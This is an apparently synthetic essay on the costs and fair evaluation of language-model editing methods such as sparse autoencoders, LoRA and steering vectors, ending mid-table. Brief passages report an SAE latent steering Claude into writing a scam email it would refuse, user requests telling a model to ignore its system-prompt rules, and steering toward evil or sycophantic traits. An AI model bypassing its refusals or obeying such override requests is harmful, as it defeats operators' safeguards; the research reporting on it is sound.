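# Comparing model-editing methods with different upfront and per-edit costs

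## Upfront costs, per-edit costs and the methods that carry them

Model editing means changing how a trained language model behaves without building a new model. An edit is one intended change, such as giving a new answer to a factual question or bringing a certain topic into whatever the model writes. Engineers can change the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or its prompt. The methods differ considerably in their upfront and per-edit costs. Finetuning, which is further training on examples, requires almost nothing upfront but a training run for each edit. Other methods require a large investment before the first edit, after which each further edit takes little work. The best known of these is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries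 of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, or latent, may stand for a concept, and engineers can turn the latent up or down to get more or less of that concept.

In May 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that holding one latent at ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising another made it write a scam email that it would ordinarily have refused to write. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, praised the experiments but doubted that they showed the method to be competitive. The researchers had not chosen a list of edits in advance and then used the SAE to make them. They also had not compared the SAE edits with other ways of making specific changes to a model, such as finetuning,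 steering and direct weight editing. Casper conceded that a good comparison would be hard, because an SAE needs so much computation upfront that the effort behind one edit is difficult to compare with the effort another method needs, but he thought baselines were still necessary.

The complaint about baselines is a little too strong. For a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues took the same positive and negative examples that had led them to a latent, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and tried to steer the model with the resulting direction. In most cases this failed where the latent had worked. But a handful of examples is a poor ration for the rival method, and the researchers themselves left open whether the advantage would matter in practice. (With a proper dataset for each concept, the simple subtraction beat SAE latents in a later benchmark, as Wu, Arora and colleagues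 (2025), in *AxBench*, found.)

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also contains the economic case for SAEs. Dictionary learning is a "one-time cost" that "amortizes" the work of finding directions, whereas a conventional steering vector may need a purpose-built dataset for every concept. To amortise a cost is to spread it over the edits that draw on it, so the strength of the argument depends on how many edits there are. (The "amortised inference" of the SAE literature is something else: as O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, it is the encoder's learned shortcut for finding the active latents without solving an optimisation problem for each input.)

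### The cost model

A simple formula puts both kinds of method on one scale:

$$\text{total cost} = F + N(e + m r)$$

The upfront cost $F$ is everything the operator must spend before a method can make its first edit. $N$ is the number of edits, and the per-edit cost $e$ is what each one adds in data, training, search, tuning and checking. Each edit is then used $m$ times, and the running cost $r$ is the extra computation each use needs compared with the unedited model. All the costs must be in the same unit, whether dollars, hours on a graphics processor (GPU) or FLOPs (floating-point operations, a count of computation that does not depend on hardware or prices).

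$N$ is the number of edits that somebody wants and makes, so it isn't 34 million just because the largest of the Anthropic dictionaries has about that many latents. The formula also assumes that the methods work equally well, so it doesn't account for edits that fail.

### How each method makes an edit

**Prompting.** The operator puts an instruction ahead of every user request. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, a second language model writes this instruction from the name of a concept. $F$ is zero and $e$ is close to zero, but $r$ is not, because the model has to process the extra text at every use. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) remark in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since the model's developer trained it to follow instructions. If the developer would do that training whichever editing method came afterwards, it doesn't affect the cost comparison,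 because it adds the same amount to every total. It would count towards the cost of prompting for somebody who had to add instruction training only to make prompting work.

**Full finetuning** continues training on examples of the wanted behaviour and adjusts every weight in the model, so each edit produces a complete new set of weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 350 gigabytes, so a hundred separately finetuned models would fill about 35 terabytes. Full finetuning has no upfront cost and adds no computation when the model is used. Nearly all of its cost is the per-edit cost $e$, which is high enough to limit experiments. Wu and colleagues finetuned for only 20 of their 500 concepts because of limited resources, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 23 methods, made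 the same reduction.

**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added as a correction. A layer that used to compute $W_0x$ now computes $W_0x + BAx$. On GPT-3, this cut the stored file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Training ran about 25% faster. Someone still has to supply the training examples, so $e$ is smaller but not zero. An operator can add $BA$ into $W_0$ before use, which makes $r$ zero, but Hu and colleagues point out that this makes it awkward to process requests for different edits in one batch. Keeping the matrices separate avoids that problem but adds some delay.

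**A difference-in-means steering vector.** A steering vector is a direction that the operator adds to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), divides this kind of work into two steps, first locating a concept by feeding the model contrasting inputs and then using the contrast to change the model's behaviour. The simplest version computes a vector $w$ by averaging the activations over texts that express the concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not. The edited model replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ is the steering factor, a number the operator chooses to set the strength of the edit. The method has no upfront cost and needs no gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn). The per-edit cost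 consists of the contrasting texts, a pass of the model over each, and the search for a steering factor that is strong enough to work but weak enough to leave the output readable. When the edited model runs, it performs only one extra vector addition per token.

**A learned steering vector.** ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also produces a single direction but finds it by training. Gradient descent adjusts the vector until the model, with the vector added, assigns high probability to example responses that contain the concept. A second term in the objective penalises the vector's response to all but the few tokens where it is strongest, so the same direction can also detect the concept. The costs arise at the same stages as those of the difference-in-means vector, with the addition of a training run. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) puts that run at about 666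 trillion FLOPs per vector.

**An SAE latent.** Training the SAE is the upfront cost. To make an edit, the operator finds a latent that matches the concept and fixes its value at some number $\alpha$. In the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, the SAE encodes the activation $x$, the chosen latent gets its new value, and the SAE decodes the result. The part of $x$ that the SAE had failed to rebuild then goes back in. Every term except the chosen latent cancels, which leaves

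$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f,$$

where $z_f$ is the latent's current value and $d_f$ its direction in the dictionary. So an SAE edit is a steering vector whose strength adapts to the text. With common encoder types the operator needs to compute only that one latent, and $r$ stays small. In TopK SAEs, where latents compete for a fixed number of active places, the whole encoder has to run.

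The size of $e$ for an SAE is less settled. Templeton and colleagues call the search for a latent fast and cheap, typically requiring only one or a few well-chosen prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering out of SAEs than Wu and colleagues had, but it took more work. They matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and then generated 20 responses at each of 20 strengths for every selected latent. A dictionary may also have no good latent for the desired edit, in which case the operator spends effort on a failed search and then has to use another method.

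**A direct weight edit.** MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes facts into a model's weights, for instance that Michael Jordan plays baseball. It starts with a statistic $C_0$, gathered once for each layer that will change, which summarises the inputs that layer normally receives. Then, for each fact, gradient descent finds a vector that makes the model produce the new answer when it stands in for the activation at the subject's last token. A formula turns these vectors into a change in the layer's weights:

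$$\Delta = R K^{T}\,(C_0 + K K^{T})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the layer's inputs for the subjects of the new facts, and $R$ is the difference between the layer's current and desired outputs for those inputs. The term $C_0$ limits the change along directions that existing memories use. MEMIT spreads the update over several layers, six in GPT-J.

This gives MEMIT a modest $F$, a small $e$ and no running cost. In the experiments of *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), computing the statistic took 100,000 text samples, and making 10,000 edits to GPT-J took about nine hours. MEMIT updates each edited layer once for a whole batch of facts, so the average cost of an edit depends on the batch size, and a constant $e$ is an approximation.

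A **hypernetwork** is a network trained once to produce the edit for any request. Sun and colleagues' HyperSteer reads a description of the wanted behaviour and returns a steering vector. It was trained on up to 16,000 such descriptions and can also handle concepts it never saw in training. Like an SAE, it has a large $F$, and its $e$ can be as small as the effort of writing a sentence. The strongest version also adds computation at run time, because it reads the model's activations on the user's prompt and has to compute a new vector for every prompt. The largest network of this type has almost exactly as many parameters as the two-billion-parameter model it was built to steer. A weaker version reads only the description, so its vector can be reused across prompts.

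### When the cheaper method changes

Suppose a company is choosing between an SAE and LoRA (the figures here are invented). Training the SAE takes 900 GPU-hours. Each edit then takes 1 GPU-hour to find and tune a latent, plus 0.0001 GPU-hours every time the edited model is used. The company expects 10,000 uses per edit, so each SAE edit takes 2 GPU-hours in total, on top of the initial 900. A LoRA edit takes 5 GPU-hours and adds no compute in use once it is merged into the weights.

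| Number of edits | SAE, in GPU-hours (900 + 2N) | LoRA, in GPU-hours (5N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 902 | 5 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 500 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 5,000 |

For a company planning 100 edits, LoRA takes far fewer GPU-hours in total than the SAE, but for 1,000 edits the SAE takes fewer. The totals are equal at 300 edits, the break-even number for this pair. That number also depends on how many requests each edit serves. If each serves 40,000 instead of 10,000, running an SAE edit takes 4 GPU-hours, which brings its total to 5, the same as a LoRA edit. The SAE then never makes up for its 900 upfront GPU-hours, however many edits the company makes.

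Charging the whole upfront cost $F$ to one edit distorts the comparison, and so does leaving $F$ out. In the first case, the SAE takes 902 GPU-hours against 5 for the other method, or about 180 times as much compute, but this assumes that the dictionary is used only once. In the second case, the SAE takes 2 GPU-hours against 5, so it looks better even for a company that has no dictionary and wants only one edit.

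The second mistake is easier to make by accident, because so much research starts from SAEs that somebody else has trained. Jørgensen and Hansen state that their whole experiment runs on a single node of H100 processors within 24 hours for most of their datasets. That time doesn't include training the SAEs, because they used Gemma Scope, a published set for Google's Gemma 2 models. An $F$ near zero is right for another user of Gemma 2, but badly wrong for a developer whose own model has no SAE yet. The label "optimization-free" can mislead in the same way. Yang and colleagues apply it to SAE steering as well as difference-in-means, which is accurate for picking a latent but ignores the long optimisation needed to train the SAE.

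Sun and colleagues avoid both mistakes, since they divide the compute for training the hypernetwork by the number of concepts in its training set. But that number is not $N$, the number of edits an operator makes. An operator who trains on 16,000 concepts and then makes twelve edits spreads the training compute over only those twelve.

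## Choosing the edits and the test of success

Comparing methods by cost is fair only if they make the same edits about equally well. Whether they do depends on which edits are tested and what counts as success, so a bad choice of either can determine the result regardless of the costs.

### Fixing the list before looking in the dictionary

In SAE demonstrations, a researcher often notices a latent in the dictionary with a striking effect, turns it up and reports what happened. The Golden Gate Bridge edit worked, but, as Casper complained, nobody had listed it as a goal beforehand, so it doesn't show how often a dictionary will contain the latent an operator needs.

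An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the distortion. Suppose an operator wants 100 edits, and the dictionary has good latents for 30 of them. The SAE gets a quality score of 1.2 on those 30 and 0 on the other 70, while LoRA gets 0.7 on all 100. An evaluator who tests only edits with good latents will report 1.2 for the SAE and 0.7 for LoRA. On the operator's full list, the SAE averages 0.36 and LoRA still averages 0.7.

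The list of edits should come from people who want them and have not seen the dictionary. User complaints, policy changes and requests from a product team are reasonable sources. If the list is too long to test in full, the evaluator can draw a random sample. The evaluator should also set a few edits aside for tuning. Hypernetworks likewise need a test on concepts that were not in their training data.

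A concept that is missing from the dictionary should count as a failure, because the operator still wants the edit. The operator can make the missing edits with LoRA, but the failed searches still use compute. In the cost example, a successful SAE edit takes the company 2 GPU-hours, including its use, and a LoRA edit takes 5. A failed search takes 1 GPU-hour, so an edit that falls back on LoRA takes 6. If half the wanted edits have a usable latent, the average is 4 GPU-hours. The saving per edit over LoRA alone then falls from 3 GPU-hours to 1, and the break-even number of edits rises from 300 to 900. If only a quarter have one, the average is 5 GPU-hours, the same as LoRA alone, so the SAE never recovers its upfront compute.

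Which concepts an SAE misses depends partly on chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents. A second SAE might therefore fill some of the gaps, but it would require another training run.

### How AxBench tests an edit

Many later claims about SAE steering rely on AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It has four steering tasks, one for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters). Each task has 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. In half of the examples, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers an instruction and includes the concept. The other half are ordinary answers without it.

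To test an edit, the researchers draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests, and let the edited model write up to 128 tokens in reply to each. GPT-4o-mini then acts as the judge. It gives every reply a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for how well the reply incorporates the concept ($c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks,

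$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which also runs from 0 to 2 and is zero if any of the marks is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example from their own use of the benchmark. They steered a model towards China and asked it what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and it replied with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. An ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0, which seems right for a reply that is useless to the person asking.

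For each method with a steering factor, Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths per concept, choose the best on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five. Prompting and finetuning have no such factor in this benchmark, so they get one attempt. The table gives each method's average score over the four tasks and its win rate against the SAE on individual concepts, with a tie counting as half a win.

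| Method | Average steering score (0 to 2) | Win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | n/a |

LoReFT, second in the table, is a form of finetuning that learns a small correction to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. The SAE trails the four best methods by a large margin on both measures. Its gap to difference-in-means is less clear, because that method's average is about 45% higher than the SAE's but its win rate is under 59%, so the SAE latent did as well or better on many concepts.

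The table leaves out full finetuning, which averaged 0.676 on its 20 concepts per task and was tested only on the smaller model. If concepts vary in difficulty by the same amount for every method, a mean over 20 concepts has a standard error five times as large as a mean over 500. The 20-concept mean is too imprecise to show whether full finetuning beats LoRA, let alone to justify its much higher per-edit cost.

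### Whether the concept list favours SAEs

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with short descriptions. Language models wrote most of these descriptions from texts on which the latent was active. The benchmark therefore breaks the rule about fixing the list first. Every concept on its list is the label of some latent in the dictionary, so none can be missing from the dictionary. This gives the SAE a considerable advantage that it would not have if an operator used an independent list.

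The same choice also hurts the SAE when a label is wrong, because the latent pushes the model towards one concept and the judge scores it on another. The other methods don't have this problem, since they use the label as the definition of the edit and build the edit from examples that fit it. Wu and colleagues concede that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the poor SAE result. Some labels also describe edits that an operator probably wouldn't request, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", which is one of the published samples.

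The SAEs for the smaller model were also at a disadvantage because they came from the base version of Gemma 2. None existed for the instruction-tuned version, which the benchmark steers. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the low SAE score, because the score is just as low on the larger model, whose SAEs did come from the instruction-tuned version.

AxBench alone doesn't show which bias is larger. The guaranteed match raises the SAE score, and the bad labels lower it. The size of the first effect depends on how many concepts an independent list would miss, and the size of the second depends on how many labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues measured neither.

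### The same examples and the same tuning

Every method should be free to use the same labelled examples. If LoRA gets 144 examples and the SAE gets only a label, the result can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. If a method can work without examples, the comparison should count that as a lower per-edit cost rather than withhold the examples from it in the quality test.

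Wu and colleagues tried to even this out with a variant called SAE-A, which used the training examples to search the dictionary for the latent that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This made the SAE much better at detecting concepts, raising its average AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.695 to 0.917. But its steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The labelled data helped to find latents that respond to a concept, but these were apparently not the latents that produce it.

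Tuning effort can matter as much as data. Wu and colleagues tuned the trained methods on ten concepts that also appear among the 500, but this overlap is too small to matter much. A bigger problem is probably that, for methods that can both detect and steer, they saved computation by choosing the settings that detected best. One such method, a steering vector trained directly to make the example answers likely, came last with an average of 0.026.

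That score of 0.026 was not a good reason to drop trained steering vectors, as a later project showed. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave each combination of method and training objective 72 tuning runs on the Gemma 2 models. It also varied the steering factor during training, which made the training more stable. With the same basic objective, a single trained vector scored between 0.568 and 0.788 on the four tasks, and its average of 0.650 was slightly above the original LoRA figure. Tuning was not the only change between the two projects.

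LoRA's score of 0.641 at layer 20 of the smaller model may also be too low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts with the same model, after trying four learning rates and choosing the one with the best steering score. Its replies were only 64 tokens long and its instructions were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, other methods should be compared with a tuned LoRA.

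An evaluator should fix the tuning effort for each method in advance and report it. Giving each method the same number of runs is a reasonable start, but it is better to give each the same amount of compute for tuning, since training LoRA takes more compute than trying another strength for a latent.

### Choosing latents by what they do

A plausible explanation for SAE-A's failure is that selecting a latent by the texts that activate it often yields one that detects the concept but can't steer the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to a pattern in the input from latents that change the output. In a sample from the Gemma 2 models, few latents did both. Latents in early layers mostly responded to the input, and latents that promoted particular words appeared mainly in the last third of the model.

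Their remedy is an output score, which takes one pass of the model per latent. They multiply the latent's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then turn the latent up strongly while the model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and check whether those tokens become likely. If $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of these tokens, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

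$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

A latent with a score near zero has little effect on the words it supposedly stands for.

On the larger Gemma 2 model, removing latents with an output score below 0.1 raised the average AxBench result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues conclude that SAEs come close to supervised methods once the operator picks the right latents. They compare their results with AxBench's figures for ReFT-r1 (0.630 and 0.401) and LoRA (0.602 and 0.580).

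That comparison doesn't hold up, because the filter removes concepts along with latents. Each AxBench concept has one latent, so whoever drops the latent drops the concept from the average, while the rival methods keep all 500. The published figures allow a rough correction. Suppose the filter kept a share $k$ of the concepts at layer 20. No score can be negative, so the kept concepts alone contribute $0.546k$ to the unfiltered average, and this can't exceed 0.293. Hence $k$ is at most 54%. If the removed concepts count as failures, the score over the whole list is again at most 0.293, exactly what the SAE achieved without any filter. (This assumes that both averages come from the same set of replies.)

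Arad and colleagues also scored replies differently from AxBench, with a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), a lower sampling temperature and different instructions. They averaged each mark over the five test replies before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise a score but never lower it. For example, if two replies get marks of 2, 0, 2 and 0, 2, 2, each scores 0, so their average is 0, but averaging the marks first gives 1, 1, 2 and a score of 1.2. Before any filtering, their SAE scored 0.387 at layer 31, compared with the 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had found. This difference is much larger than the 0.069 by which the filtered SAE beat ReFT-r1.

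The output score can't supply a missing latent, but it still gives the operator an early warning that a latent won't work, so they can turn to LoRA before searching for the right strength. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, look for an even earlier warning in the dictionary itself. They found that the number and closeness of a latent's neighbours partly predict how strongly an operator must steer with it, with rank correlations as strong as −0.546. On one of their models, Qwen3-8B, these measures helped predict which latents would respond at all, but could not rank those that did. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it, and suggests that related latents can be just as effective.

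### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions of the latents with their Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", from eleven forums. For each latent and tag, they checked how well the latent's activity in a post predicted the tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 pairs that matched best. On several forums, SAE steering with these pairs scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but it did not match prompting's score.

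Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts after seeing which latents matched, so a tag could enter the test only if some latent already predicted it well. Tags without a good latent were left out rather than counted as failures. This is a reasonable way to test whether latents have the effects that their labels suggest, which was one of their aims. But an operator can't use the result to estimate what share of a list of wanted edits the dictionary would cover.

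The LoRA figure also comes from a different test. Jørgensen and Hansen copied it from AxBench, where LoRA used Neuronpedia's clumsy descriptions, and did not train LoRA on their own simpler tags. When they reran prompting on the new tags, its score rose too, which they say may be because the model understands simple labels better. LoRA would probably have gained for the same reason. The claim "on par with LoRA" is therefore unproven, but the comparison with prompting is sound because both sides used the same tags and instructions.

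Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength of each edit more heavily than Wu and colleagues did. AxBench selects the strength separately for every concept, so they misread it when they say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents. AxBench chooses among 14 strengths on five instructions, which takes 70 replies. Jørgensen and Hansen chose among 20 strengths on 15 instructions at a time, which takes 300 replies, and tested the choice on the remaining five. Testing on separate instructions keeps the tuning from inflating the score, but an operator who wants that score has to run the larger search. Prompting had no comparable search, such as writing 20 prompts per concept and keeping the best.

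Extra tuning probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench. Latents their pipeline selected did better than random ones even with the old labels, and removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Both selection and relabelling seem to have helped. They also kept one of their two layers and four of the forums out of their tuning, which makes it less likely that they merely fitted the pipeline to its test. But when they tried the method on a model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B, they could not steer it well with its published SAEs.

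The rebuttal shows that AxBench's 0.165 understates what a good latent can do. But none of these projects tested an independent list of edits while also letting the SAE operator search by output effects, giving LoRA the same labels, and counting the missing concepts. How well the SAE would perform on an operator's own list is therefore still unknown.

### Prompting as a baseline

Jørgensen and Hansen's objection that prompting is an unfair baseline has some merit when the question is how well an SAE has captured a model's concepts, because a latent can perform worse than a prompt and still be meaningful. The objection doesn't matter to an operator choosing a method, and they themselves accept that prompting's lead matters for most practical uses.

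The prompting score also seems reliable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 on the larger Gemma 2 model with a new set of prompts, against 1.075 in AxBench at the same layer. Some newer methods score higher. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) train a vector for every layer to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, with a strength that varies by token. At layer 20, the published prompting scores are 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.075 on the larger one. Their method scored 0.871 and 1.120, and a flow-based method in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) scored 1.025 and 1.185. Neither method uses an SAE, so an SAE now has to compete with better steering vectors as well as with prompts.

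Wu, Yu and colleagues found that prompting still did best on larger models. They tested 100 concepts, with longer replies, on two Gemma 3 models. Prompting scored 1.486 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.547 on the 27-billion-parameter one, while their best steering vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. Results from a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore overstate how well the alternatives compare with prompting.

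The ranking can reverse for a different kind of edit. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested suppression, where the model has to keep a concept out of its answers. Prompting again did best when users behaved normally. They then wrote user requests that told the model to ignore 20 rules of the sort found in system prompts. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the better of two prompting set-ups scored 0.427 and a steering vector scored 0.870. Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. An operator whose edits must survive hostile users needs to test suppression edits under attack, because a benchmark that only adds topics to friendly conversations will give the wrong ranking.

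### Side effects

An edit can succeed at its purpose and still damage the model. AxBench measures part of this damage with its relevance and fluency scores. As Wu and colleagues raised the steering factor, the relevance score fell for every method. When Jørgensen and Hansen compared only the concept scores, SAE steering came close to prompting, so most of its deficit on the overall score came from worse answers. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production.

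The relevance mark is a weak test. Wu and colleagues tell the judge to consider only whether the reply is on the topic of the request, regardless of how informative it is. A fluent reply on the right topic can therefore get full marks even if every fact in it is wrong. To measure correctness, an evaluator has to add questions with known answers and compare the model's accuracy with and without the edit.

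AxBench also has no requests that the edit should leave unaffected, because the concept is supposed to appear in every reply. Many real edits are narrower. If a company wants its model to recommend a doctor when users describe chest pain, the evaluator should also ask about sore feet and tax returns. If the edit changes one fact, the test should include similar facts that ought to stay the same. Safety behaviour should be tested separately, especially after finetuning, which Heyman and Vandeputte note can accidentally override a model's guardrails. The evaluator should use the same requests for all methods, including prompting, whose extra text is present in every conversation.

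The judge needs checking too. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that plainly reflected the steered topic but scored 0 for the concept. A latent labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and one labelled "training" made it fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", though the drawing deserved a low score anyway. In a small trial, Danish students were somewhat more generous than the model judge on some marks, but the trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. Before trusting small differences, it is worth having people mark a sample of replies from each method without telling them which is which.

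### Equal cost or equal quality

Methods usually differ in both the resources they use and the quality of their edits, so an evaluator has to hold one of these fixed. The evaluator can give every method the same resources and compare the quality of the edits, or set a standard that an edit must meet and compare the resources each method uses to meet it.

Comparing methods at equal budgets suits an operator with a fixed budget, but it is awkward for an SAE. In the earlier example, the dictionary adds 9 GPU-hours to each edit if the company makes 100 edits, but only 0.9 if it makes 1,000. The evaluator can't set an equal budget per edit without assuming the number of edits, which is often the quantity in question. Fixing the quality is better for a break-even calculation, because the totals are then for the same result.

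Heyman and Vandeputte show how to compare methods at equal coherence, which is one aspect of quality. They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and had a judge rate the trait and the coherence of the replies from 0 to 100. Stronger steering gives more of the trait but less coherence. For each method, they therefore searched for two steering strengths, one that gave coherence just above a target and one that gave coherence just below it, and interpolated the trait score between them.

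The coherence target determined whether their single-layer steering method scored higher than prompting. With coherence held at 80 on Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 98.8 for the traits, against 95.7 for prompting. That comparison wrongly favored steering, because the prompted replies were more coherent than 80. When the steered replies had to match the prompted ones in coherence, the method's trait score fell to 74.7, and the score for a plain difference-in-means vector fell from 49.8 to 30.2.

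Methods with matching benchmark scores can still differ by a similar trade-off. The all-layer method that beat prompting on AxBench did so by getting more of the concept into the replies, but on the smaller model the replies were noticeably less relevant. Whether that is an improvement depends on the operator's priorities and can't be determined from the harmonic mean.

A minimum standard can also bring back the selection problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes an attempt to require minimum fluency and relevance on AxBench. To keep the comparison even, it included only concepts on which every method met the minimum. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the scores became misleading. When the minimum rose from 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2, one method's reported gain rose from 96% to 119% because the concepts it handled badly had dropped out. Above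 1.7, no concepts were left. If the failures had stayed in the average as failures, a stricter standard could not have made any method look better.

AxBench gives the trained methods the same examples and reports each method's quality at its best available strength, regardless of what it took to get there. Its averages can't go straight into a cost formula, because it holds neither cost nor quality fixed and because an average doesn't show how many edits succeed. An average of 0.6 could mean that every edit is mediocre, or that 60% of the edits score 1 and the rest fail completely. The operator can use more than half the edits in the second case, but perhaps none in the first. A more useful report would give the number of edits on the list that meet the standard and the total spent on the whole list, including failed searches. Dividing the spending by the number of successes isn't enough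 by itself, because the failures are not random. For example, trying again won't help if the dictionary has no latent for the concept.

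## Measuring the upfront cost of a dictionary

The cost of a dictionary is easier to estimate than the quality of its edits. Research papers often report only the final training run, which may be a small part of the total. The full bill has six items, in the order in which the work happens:

1. Generating activations. The model reads billions of tokens of text while the researchers record its activations at the place where they want a dictionary.
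2. Storing the activations, if more than one training run will use them.
3. Training the SAE.
4. Sweeps and failed runs. A sweep is a set of runs that differ in one setting, such as how many latents may be active at once. Often the operator uses only one of the resulting SAEs.
5. Labelling the latents, so that operators can search for a concept by name.
6. Checking how well the SAE rebuilds activations and whether its latents do what their labels suggest.

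Salaries are extra and may exceed all of these costs. MEMIT needs only a small version of the first item, the statistic it gathers for each layer. Who should pay for a dictionary is a separate question, since many people can use the same one.

### FLOPs, accelerator-hours and money

FLOPs are the best unit for comparing methods that ran on different hardware. Accelerator-hours, the time a GPU or similar chip is occupied, are better for planning a run because they include the time chips spend waiting for data. The final comparison between methods should be in money, since it is the only one of these units that also covers storage, paid labelling services and salaries.

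For the computation, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a simple estimate:

$$C = 2MD + 6PD$$

$M$ is the number of parameters in the language model, $P$ the number in the SAE, and $D$ the number of training tokens. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because computing the gradients is roughly twice as much work as the forward pass. An SAE with $n$ latents on $d$-dimensional activations has about $2nd$ parameters.

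GPU time estimated from FLOPs can be far too low. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the smallest Gemma 2 model, using 500 million tokens. The formula gives about $3.6\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, which an A100 GPU could do in a little over three hours at its peak speed. Each run took about twelve hours, roughly four times as long.

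### One SAE from Gemma Scope

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give enough detail in *Gemma Scope* to calculate the compute needed to train a single SAE. One of their standard SAE sizes has 131,072 latents, and they train it on 8 billion tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, such an SAE has about 940 million parameters, so training it takes $6 \times 0.94\times10^{9} \times 8\times10^{9} \approx 4.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs.

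Eight TPUv3 chips (Google's own accelerators) process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so the run takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Together with the FLOP estimate, this time implies that the chips ran at about 52% of their peak speed, close to the 50.8% that Lieberum and colleagues report. An H100 GPU has about eight times the peak speed of a TPUv3, so the same training would take roughly 25 H100-hours, and a figure in accelerator-hours is hard to interpret unless the report names the accelerator.

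Generating the activations with a full pass of the 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes about $1.4\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, three times the compute needed to train on them. For an SAE halfway up the model, the pass can stop at that layer, which halves this figure, but it still exceeds the training compute. Storing the activations takes about 100 TiB (110 TB) of disk.

To express all the costs in dollars, we assume that a chip-hour costs $2 and a terabyte of storage costs $20 a month. We also assume that the researchers train the SAE at five sparsity levels and keep one, and that a language model labels the latents at the July 2024 prices published by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

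| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating activations (full pass) | $1.4\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, about 620 chip-hours | $1,240 |
| Storing them for one month | 100 TiB | $2,200 |
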